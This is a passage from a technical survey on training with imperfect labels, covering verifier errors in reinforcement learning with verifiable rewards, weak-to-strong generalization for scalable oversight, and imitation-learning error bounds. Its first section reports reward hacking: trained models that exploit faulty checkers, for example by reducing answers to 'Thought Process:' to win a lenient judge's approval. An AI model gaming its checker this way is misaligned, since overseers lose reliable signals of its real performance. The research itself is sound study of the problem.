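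### When the label is a grade on the learner's own answer

Wrong labels have become a practical problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training large language models. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers marked 1 more likely. The checker may be a program that compares the final answer with a key, a set of software tests, or another language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong.

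If the checker rejects a share ρ₊ of correct answers and accepts a share ρ₋ of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 1 − ρ₊ and wrong ones receive ρ₋. The difference is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, the same factor as before, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls J. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper's analysis predicts slower learning when J is positive, none when it is zero and collapse when it is negative, and its experiments on programming tasks match these predictions. But J doesn't fully determine accuracy. With J held at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8% with a perfect checker.

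It also matters how the errors are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and corrupted the test results in several ways. When they reversed all the marks for a question together, with a 20% chance each time, the final score stayed within one point of clean training, though a loss of nearly three points is within the uncertainty. Reversing a whole group with probability p multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2p and keeps its direction. When they reversed the marks of individual answers, an error rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this result rests on two runs. A likely reason is that training compares answers within a group. If every answer is correct, accurate marks give the model nothing to learn from, but a single false mark makes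 one answer look worse than the others.

In all these experiments the checker's mistakes are random. When a learner writes its own answers instead of training on fixed labels, it can move towards answers the checker wrongly accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the task is to replace six digits using a table, and the checker looks only at the last replacement. It never rejects a correct answer, but a model can earn full marks while getting the first five replacements wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. In another, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Such errors can cause these failures even if they are rare at first,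 because training makes them more common.

Cai and colleagues adapt the loss corrections to this setting. In their backward version, the corrected mark is (mark − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). With 30% of correct answers rejected (ρ₊ = 0.3) and 10% of wrong ones accepted (ρ₋ = 0.1), a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.17, which average out to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Rescaling marks within each group would cancel this correction, so they apply it after that step. Their forward version needs only ρ₊. It gives each passed answer a weight of ρ₊ and each failed one a weight of ρ₊ − 1, so that correct answers get zero weight on average and wrong ones get pushed down.

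To estimate ρ₊, they send a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. ρ₊ is the share of correct answers that the first checker rejected, which is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that were wrong. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's review found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. If a checker like that accepted as many answers as it rejected, and every accepted answer was correct, ρ₊ would be 38.5/138.5, or 28%. The estimate needs repeating because error rates can change as the model improves. In one study that did not involve training, a checker working without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one.

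Gupta and Joshi put the forward correction's gain with real checkers at 1.2 to 2.8 points. They found no test of either correction against errors that the model can learn to exploit. They warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so other models may tolerate more or less noise. In one comparison, a Qwen model lost about four points when 40% of questions had reversed marks, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

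The corrections also failed against wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes. Those errors depend on the question, and the learner already tends to make them. Forward correction did not help even when given the true error rates. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong, and only rechecking the keys worked.

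## Training a strong model on a weaker teacher's labels

A model trained on another model's wrong answers can copy them, as happened with the faulty answer keys. But it often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied the answers, even when that model is much weaker. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*, and they call the weaker model the teacher and the stronger one the student.

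Interest in this kind of training comes from AI safety. Developers train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings become unreliable when people can't judge the work, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI could not yet study people supervising models more capable than they are, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) they had small models supervise large ones instead.

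### The 2023 experiment

The researchers started from pretrained models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, and trained them further on each task. For most tasks they followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model on half of the data with correct labels. This model, the teacher, then labelled the other half.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
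3. They trained the same larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could be expected to do.

Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, compares the three accuracies:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as with correct labels scores 1. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later work has adopted the same procedure.

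In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling, or about 42% of the gap. A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so it recovered 58%. The measure describes how much of a student's ability the labels bring out, so a less accurate student can score higher.

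The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, with yes-or-no answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
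| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which of two chat answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences: about 10 to 20 points |

The poor result on predicting human preferences matters most for the original worry, because developers use such predictions to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without further training, so training on the teacher's labels made them lose skill they already had.

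The confidence term mixes the teacher's label with the student's own current answer. The training target is

(1 − α) · teacher's probability + α · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1,

and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, and the student becomes more certain of "yes" against its teacher's advice. To keep the student from drifting towards one answer, the researchers set the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes". That is easy when a task has two equally common answers and impractical when it has thousands. The term also slightly hurt smaller students, whose own answers were less worth trusting.

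A robust loss from the literature on noisy labels did no better than ordinary training. Training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the teacher's accuracy was around 60%, but not when it was 70% or 80%.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on the labels of a teacher with 70% because the two know different things. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of questions, well above the teacher's 70%. The student would have nothing to add if it were right only where the teacher was. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest that the teacher's labels mostly tell a pretrained student which task to do, and that the student already knows much of how to do it.

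A teacher's labels can also train a student to use a cue that the teacher itself can't use. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove this for a simple artificial task. Each example contains an easy cue, a hard cue or both, plus random noise. The hard cue can appear with either sign, so its contributions cancel in a linear teacher. The teacher is therefore right only half the time when the hard cue appears alone. When both cues appear, it uses the easy one and labels most examples correctly. The student, a network with one more layer, learns to use the hard cue from those examples and can then label examples that have only that cue. This requires enough examples with both cues.

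With plentiful data, Oh and colleagues' student reaches almost zero error while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their simulations, training it until it fitted every label raised its error back to about the teacher's level. With scarce data, the student memorises the noise in individual examples, as large networks can with any wrong labels. Whether this ruins its accuracy depends on how many examples it has.

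### How much early stopping can gain

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the gain for a network simple enough to analyse. Its inputs x are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and it computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ wᵢ · max(0, uᵢ·x),

where the sum runs over m neurons. The directions uᵢ are random and fixed, and only the weights wᵢ learn.

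The teacher has m = d^α neurons, and its weights minimise the mean squared error on the true function f*, so its only flaw is having too few neurons. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts with every weight at zero and trains on the teacher's outputs by gradient descent in very small steps, with unlimited inputs. The true function is a *spherical harmonic* of degree k₀, where k₀ is 1 or an even number, scaled so that its mean square is 1. Spherical harmonics are building blocks for functions on a sphere, much as sine waves are for sounds, and a higher degree means finer detail.

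Let L_T and L_S be the mean squared errors of the teacher and the student, and let λ be the rate at which the student learns components of degree k₀. The theorem says that if the student stops at time

T = (log m + log(1/L_T)) / λ,

then, as d grows,

L_T ≍ d^−(α − k₀) when α > k₀, and L_S ≍ L_T².

The sign ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor that does not depend on d". When α ≤ k₀, the teacher has too few neurons to learn the function, and both errors stay at a constant level. Oliveira and Paquette prove the theorem for formulas that approximate the two errors, and assume without proof that the formulas become exact for this network as d grows. Their simulations with d up to 28 agree closely. They also prove that, under the same formulas, no stopping time gives an error below L_T², whatever the true function.

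The square comes from the geometry of the teacher's best possible output, which is the part of f* that its neurons can express. This output contains f* multiplied by 1 − L_T. If L_T is 0.1, the output is 0.9 f* plus unwanted components. The missing tenth of f* contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the teacher's error, and the unwanted components contribute the other 0.09. A student that copied only the 0.9 f* would have an error of 0.01.

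Early stopping comes close to this because the student learns components of degree k in time that grows as d^(k+1). If k₀ is 2 and the teacher has d³ neurons, the student learns f* in about d³ time, up to a logarithmic factor. Most of the teacher's unwanted components have degree 4 or more and take at least d⁵ time to learn. The student will not have learned f* if training stops too soon, and it will reproduce the teacher exactly if training continues indefinitely.

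The right time to stop training depends on the function being learned, which the trainer does not know. A function with both coarse and fine parts may have no ideal stopping time. In one example, the student is already copying the teacher's errors in the coarse part by the time it learns the fine part, and its best error is about L_T^(5/3) instead of L_T². In another, the teacher has too few neurons to learn the fine part, and no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

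### Disagreement with the teacher

Other researchers have tried to predict the gain from how much the student and teacher disagree, which a trainer can measure without correct labels. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a result of this kind for a family of losses. For squared error it says that, on average over training runs,

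student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + ε,

where the disagreement is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. The residual ε is twice the product of two typical distances, one from the student's prediction to the truth and the other from the student's prediction to the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to this student.

Suppose the truth is 10 and the teacher predicts 8 or 12 with equal probability, depending on its training data. Its mean squared error is 4. A student that always predicts 10 matches the average teacher, so ε is 0. The disagreement is 4 and the student's error is 0, which agrees with the formula. If every possible teacher predicts 12, a student that matches the average teacher also predicts 12 and has neither disagreement nor gain. A student that predicts 14 disagrees with that teacher by the same 4, but its error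 is 16. Here ε is 16, and the formula guarantees no improvement.

Disagreement therefore measures the gain only when ε is small, and a trainer with one teacher and no correct labels can't observe ε. Xu and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of teachers could substitute for the average teacher. In a regression example, they prove that ε approaches zero as the student grows while the disagreement does not, which is one reason a larger student helps. Earlier results of this type assumed that the set of functions the student can represent is convex, meaning that it includes every average of its members. This proof does not need that assumption, which neural network classifiers generally violate.

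### A student no stronger than its teacher

Early stopping and extra capacity both give the student an advantage over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a setting without either. The teacher estimates p coefficients in a linear regression from noisy examples. The student estimates the same coefficients by the same method, from m new inputs that the teacher labelled. Both train until they fit their labels exactly, and if several solutions fit, each takes the one with the smallest coefficients.

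When m is at least p, the student recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly, including the noise. When m is smaller, the labels determine only part of the teacher's solution. The student can then beat the teacher on average by keeping most of the signal and losing much of the noise, but with too few labels it loses too much of the signal. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions, the student may beat the teacher for every m below p, for one range of m, or for two separate ranges.

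In a second model the student is larger than the teacher, and the effect of extra labels depends on whether labels or neurons are scarcer. Extra labels help when neurons are scarcer, but they eventually eliminate the student's advantage when labels are. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples also eventually eliminated that advantage.

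More labels from mentor A would average out the slips, but a trained model's noise is fixed in its coefficients, so more labels from it only give a more precise estimate of the same noise.

### When the student learns the mistakes too

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it learned the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and about 10 points more than stopping when the student best matched the teacher's held-out labels. Held-out labels were a good guide under uniform noise, but here a student can score well on them by copying the teacher.

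Encouragingly, larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But these students had no prior training in imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. To test an extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into each question so that the student could copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

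They also compared kinds of error at a fixed error rate. In one experiment, teachers used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce every mistake and was hardly more accurate than its teachers. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to the same accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a teacher whose mistakes the student could reproduce, the student ignored the flips and was about as accurate as that teacher. On the language tasks, students quickly learned errors placed on the longest questions, because length is easy to detect.

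These results change what counts as a random error. A trained model usually gives the same answer to the same question, so a repeat test would class nearly all its errors as systematic. The student can still filter out errors that follow no pattern it learns during training, because across many questions they behave like mentor A's slips. The student does learn errors with a simple pattern, such as mentor B's at the red sign. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, find a similar split in linear regression, where a student can filter out the noise from the teacher's training, but its target is still the best solution the teacher's features allow. *Trust Functions* (2026), summarising other theoretical work, reports that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows correction.

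A few correct labels may help even after a student has learned some of its teacher's mistakes. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a large model's internal activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78% when they first trained the model on the weak teacher's labels and then fitted the same kind of classifier with correct ones. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

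## Recorded demonstrations or live questions: how the learner's own errors grow

A learner's errors can compound even when every label is correct. Over a long task, a learner that copies a faultless demonstrator 99% of the time can still spend much of a run in situations that no recording covers. A trainer can collect more recordings or ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches. Live questions usually take more effort, and researchers have revised their view of when they are worth asking.

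### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic result. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always picks the same action in the same state. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the share of the states the demonstrator visits in which the learner picks a different action.

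1. Until its first error, the learner passes through the same states as the demonstrator. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the learner's error rate on the states the demonstrator reaches at step t.
2. After that error, the learner may be somewhere it has never seen. In the worst case it earns nothing more, which costs at most H.
3. Adding up over all the steps gives a loss of at most H · (ε₁ + … + ε_H). The sum in brackets equals εH, so the loss is at most εH².

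The loss can't exceed the total reward, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH².

At ε = 1% and H = 100, εH² is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire run. The actual loss depends on how quickly the learner recovers from an error. If it has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers, it is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 lost steps on average. If it recovers at once, it loses one step on average.

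| Steps in the run | Off course, never recovers | Off course, until a second error cancels the first | Off course, recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 476 | 10 |

The middle column uses a formula by Kääriäinen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) as evidence that the quadratic growth does occur. The formula describes a learner that tracks whether a count is odd or even. One mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake reverses the error.

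The loss is smaller in the junction task because the reward for a whole run is at most 1. A learner that errs on 1% of junctions fails 18% of its runs, close to εH = 20%. In general, if the total reward of a run cannot exceed R, an error reduces the reward by at most R and the bound becomes εRH.

### DAgger

More recordings may do nothing to help a learner recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a person's recorded laps. Extra laps did not improve it, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a controller that copied a planning program kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached them, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do next to one.

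Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Record some runs by the demonstrator and fit a policy to them.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

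Early policies may reach states that a better one would never visit, which wastes the demonstrator's answers. The trainer can therefore let the demonstrator choose some of the actions in early rounds and fewer later on. In the experiments, letting the learner choose every action after the first round often worked best. With one lap per round, the kart never fell off the track after 15 rounds. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which picks at random among several learned policies, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

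To see why this works, suppose the learner drives for t steps and the demonstrator finishes the run. Now let the learner drive for one more step before the handover. The change costs nothing if both would have chosen the same action there. If not, it costs at most u, where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Repeating this until the learner drives the whole way gives

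loss ≤ u · H · (the learner's error rate on its own states).

DAgger keeps that last quantity small by training on the learner's own states. With enough data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of its policies loses at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy available to the learner achieves over all the collected states.

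The bound is linear in H only if u stays fixed as the task gets longer, so the demonstrator must be able to get back on course within a few steps of the learner's mistake. If a wrong exit leads to a side road and takes two steps to undo, u is 2, and an error rate of 1% loses about 2 steps in 100. If the wrong exit ruins the rest of the run, u is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. In the junction task, a wrong turn ends the run, so there is no later state to ask the demonstrator about. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat H² in the worst case, even if it can question the demonstrator throughout.

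The other requirement is a small ε. A policy that fits the demonstrator well on the ordinary route may be too simple to fit the demonstrator's answers in all the unusual states the learner reaches.

### When recordings are enough

For over a decade the standard advice was that cloning suffers over long tasks and live questions fix it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic about cloning. They analyse ordinary cloning with the log loss, the −log π(a | s) formula that most practitioners already use. Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is exactly the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator always picks the same action in the same state. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, after n recorded runs,

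J(demonstrator) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n.

The bound does not depend on H, the number of decisions in a run. With 1,000 candidate policies, a total reward of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, about 1,700 recorded runs bring the learner within 0.05 of the demonstrator's reward, whether a run has 20 decisions or 2,000.

The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the chance that the learner and the demonstrator differ on at least one decision in a run. The learner loses at most R on such runs and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most Rp. The value of p is the same whichever of the two is in control, because they act identically until they first disagree. So an estimate of p from the demonstrator's recordings also holds for the learner's own runs.

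A longer run gives the learner more chances to go wrong, but it also gives the trainer more evidence. A candidate policy that differs from the demonstrator on a random 1% of decisions goes wrong at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. But 20 recorded runs contain 2,000 decisions, and the chance that none of them shows the difference is about two in a billion. The older analysis did not account for this because it bounded the error rate per step, which need not fall as runs get longer, and then multiplied it by the length of the run.

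The result depends on N staying fixed as the task grows. If the learner has to memorise the correct exit for each of the 21 states in the junction task, N is 2²¹, and both ln N and the number of runs needed grow in proportion to the number of junctions. If one rule covers every junction, such as taking the exit nearer the taller post, extra junctions don't increase the number of runs needed. Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all practical imitation learning shares its parameters across steps in this way.

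If each step gives its own reward, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, which people had thought possible only with live questions. Foster and colleagues also prove that when one rule serves all steps, no method can do better in general, even if it asks questions and every mistake is easy to undo. Live questions keep their advantage when each step needs its own rule, because cloning's loss then grows with H² and DAgger's with uH. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the learner needs more data in either case, since its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

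In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, as predicted, when rewards were rescaled to keep the demonstrator's total the same. It did grow in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy. All of these learners had the same network architecture as their demonstrators, so they could in principle copy them exactly, which many real learners can't do.

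### Steering angles instead of exits

The new bound depends on the learner matching the demonstrator's choice exactly, which is possible when the choice is between two exits. No learner matches a steering angle exactly, so p is 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can grow much faster than quadratically with H, even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and disturbances die away by themselves. For some such systems, any learner with a smooth, deterministic policy makes errors when deployed that are exponentially larger, as H grows, than the error a learner could achieve on the demonstrator's states.

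Suppose a car drifts one millimetre off its line and its learned steering policy enlarges the drift by 5% at each step. After 100 steps the car is 13 centimetres off, and after 200 steps it is 17 metres off. If the policy instead shrank the drift by 5% per step, a new one-millimetre error at every step would never add up to more than 2 centimetres.

A learned policy can enlarge drift because the recordings stay close to the demonstrator's path and contain little information about how to steer once off it. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and can't tell from the recordings which one is real. Reactions that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Applying no control would be safe, because both systems settle by themselves, but it would imitate the demonstrator poorly. In a simulation of one such system, policies that applied no control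 or random control started with larger errors than the learned policies but ended with smaller errors than all of them.

The researchers found several ways around the problem. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several actions and executes them all before observing the system again. In the simulation, errors built up badly under plain cloning. A diffusion policy, which samples its actions from a flexible learned distribution, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time did better still. A plausible reason is that the policy can't overreact to its own drift without new observations, which gives the system time to settle.

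The other remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. If they spread widely enough around the usual path, plain cloning has only limited compounding error, even when the system would be unstable without the demonstrator's control. A trainer could get such recordings by starting runs from many positions, or by nudging the vehicle while the demonstrator drives. On some unstable systems, every method that learns only from recordings fails without that spread. Simchowitz and colleagues designed their systems to be hard, so these results show what can go wrong, not how often it does on real robots.

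### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Researchers call it *misspecification* when no policy the learner can represent matches the demonstrator's. This probably happens when a small language model copies a large one, or when a robot copies someone who can see more than its cameras capture.

Minimizing the log loss can then select the worse policy. Suppose a driver takes a wrong exit once in 1,000 runs, and the learner has only two candidate policies: one that always takes the right exit, and one that takes the wrong exit 5% of the time at every junction. The first gives a wrong exit zero probability, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as the driver's slip appears in the recordings. Training therefore selects the second, which finishes 36% of its runs.

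*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures this error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's, which is 0 when both produce the same runs with the same probabilities. With the log loss, the ratio of the learner's distance to the best available candidate's can be infinite, as in the example. Even when every candidate gives reasonable probabilities to everything, the ratio can grow in proportion to H.

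Suppose the best candidate's distance is 0.0001 and a run has 1,000 steps. Ignoring constants, minimizing the log loss may select a policy at distance 0.1. If a run's quality is a score between 0 and 1, the expected score falls by at most the square root of the distance, which is 0.01 for the best candidate and about 0.32 for the selected policy.

Rohatgi and colleagues modified the log loss so that the factor is never much worse than H. The modified loss smooths the probabilities and needs access to the demonstrator's own probabilities. The researchers also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including methods that use live questions, gets the factor below order H.

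The recordings contain the information needed to do better. An existing statistical method, which compares each candidate with its strongest rival, keeps the factor constant however long the run is, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. For a simplified kind of language model, the researchers show that no fast algorithm can get the factor far below a power of H, provided that a standard assumption from cryptography holds. Fast algorithms can still reduce it somewhat. With only two possible tokens, a fast algorithm can divide H by any fixed number K, though it needs more computation as K grows.

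### What live questions add for a weaker learner

These results concern how closely the learner reproduces the demonstrator's runs, but a learner can earn the same reward without matching them. Suppose a driver alternates between two equally good routes according to some complicated habit. Cloning and DAgger both have to learn this habit, while a learner trained only to reach the destination just has to learn that the routes are equally good.

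Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this into an algorithm called OVI. The learner never sees a reward. It starts with a set of candidate value functions, each of which assigns a value to every action in every state, and assumes that one of them is the demonstrator's true value function. OVI then builds a policy one step at a time:

1. Run the policy chosen for the earlier steps to reach the states of the current step.
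2. Ask the demonstrator what it would do there.
3. Choose a rule for this step that scores nearly as well as the demonstrator's answers under every candidate value function.

Since the rule does nearly as well under every candidate, it does nearly as well under the true one. The number of questions depends on how many value functions the learner must consider, not on how complicated the demonstrator's policy is. The proven bound is very loose, though. It grows with H⁵ and with the inverse fourth power of the tolerated loss, so for 20 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, it is tens of billions of questions before logarithmic factors.

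OVI needed far less in practice. On simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues compared it with cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that uses only recordings. The recording-based methods had 10 demonstrated runs, and the interactive ones had 10 rounds of questions. OVI did best, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the demonstrator's, which was 64 units wide.

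Recordings can't replace live questions here. Viano and colleagues prove that any method restricted to recordings needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy grows. Some popular value-based methods fail even with unlimited recordings, because the learner may take an equally good route that leads to states the demonstrator never visited.

Foster and colleagues describe a similar advantage for DAgger. In their two-step example, the demonstrator's first choice follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second choice makes up for any first one. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while one that can ask questions can skip it and learn the second step, which takes a handful of runs. They also found cases in which the demonstrator's answer in a situation it never reaches identifies its policy at once, so a learner gains by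 seeking out that situation, which DAgger doesn't do.

### A test on language-model agents

Programming agents are a natural test of how errors grow, because an agent that edits the wrong file early on may never get back to the real bug. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, to teach two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 2,338 real software problems. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and the teacher acted less often over time. Even when the student acted, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken. The researchers measured how many problems the students solved on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real bugs.

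| Student | DAgger | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.3% | 23.4% | 3.9 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 29.8% | 26.2% | 3.6 points |

The best alternative was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and the teacher scores its output token by token. This method also asks the teacher about the student's own states, so the margins of 3.9 and 3.6 points do not measure the value of live questions. They more likely reflect the benefit of letting the teacher take some turns. Early on, a weak student acting alone fails quickly, and the teacher then uses its effort on hopeless situations. Training on the teacher's successful recorded runs scored lower than on-policy distillation for both students, which is better evidence that the student's own states matter.

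On 100 held-out problems of the same kind as the training set, DAgger beat the best alternative by one problem with the smaller student and by three with the larger, margins that could be due to chance. The students were also much smaller than their teacher, which is the case where, in theory, live questions can help most.

### Choosing between the two

A trainer can run a small test to find out whether live questions are likely to be worth the effort. The trainer trains the learner on the recordings, lets it run, and asks the demonstrator about a random sample of the states the learner reached. The trainer then compares how often the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in those states and in recordings held back from training. A hundred states of each kind are enough to tell a 1% disagreement rate from a 20% one.

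If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator about as often in its own states as in the recorded ones, the recordings already cover what it meets, and more recordings are a better use of the budget than live questions. If it disagrees much more often in its own states, live questions are worth paying for, as long as the demonstrator could still rescue the run from there. Where a mistake is final, as in the junction task, the budget should go to recordings of the decisions that come before it. For continuous controls, it is worth trying chunked actions and recordings from deliberately disturbed starts before live questions, since both are usually cheaper.

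The test relies on the demonstrator's answers being right. A learner that had copied mentor B would agree with B at the red sign, and both would be wrong.

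## Sorting and weighting demonstrations of mixed quality

Large collections of recordings usually contain runs by many people, some as careless as mentor A and some as mistaken as mentor B. Robomimic, a 2021 study of robot learning by Mandlekar and colleagues, measured how much operator skill matters. Six people steered a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two were good at it, two were fair and two were weak, and each pair supplied 100 runs. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) reprints the success rates of policies cloned from different parts of the collection.

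| Operators | Runs | Success rate of the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 39% |
| Fair | 100 | 45% |
| Good | 100 | 66% |
| Weak and fair | 200 | 55% |
| Weak and good | 200 | 73% |
| All six | 300 | 78% |

The good pair's 100 demonstrations trained a better policy than 200 from the other four people. But adding the weak pair's demonstrations to the good pair's raised success by seven points, and training on only the best third gave a success rate 12 points lower than training on everything. Each figure averages three training runs and is uncertain by up to six points.

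A trainer can keep some of the value of weak runs by weighting decisions instead of deleting people. The learner then minimises

−Σ w(s, a) · log π(a | s),

where w(s, a) is the weight of a recorded decision. A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary cloning, and a weight of 0 deletes the decision. If the policy is flexible enough, the probability it gives to an action is that action's share of the total weight in that state. Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to the red sign, 40 by a careful driver who always takes the right exit and 60 by mentor B. Ordinary cloning takes the right exit 40% of the time, and a learner that picks the most common action never takes it. The weights have to come from somewhere, and the methods below differ mainly in what the trainer must supply to get them.

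### Quality scores for some of the decisions

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, ask people to score decisions. They argue that judging is easier than doing, since a basketball fan can recognise a bad pass without being able to play. They treat the collection as a mixture in which a share α of the decisions comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. A score r(s, a) is the probability that a decision came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule,

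optimal(s, a) = (r(s, a)/α) · collection(s, a),

so weighting each decision by r/α makes the collection look like recordings of the optimal policy. The average score serves as an estimate of α.

Suppose a scorer gives the right exit at the red sign 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The average score over the 100 visits is 0.42, and dividing each score by that average gives weights of 2.14 and 0.24. The 40 right exits now count as 86 visits and the 60 wrong ones as 14, so the learner takes the right exit 86% of the time.

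Scoring every decision would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues score a few and predict the rest. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are a classifier's losses for calling a decision optimal or not, its expected loss on a decision with score r is

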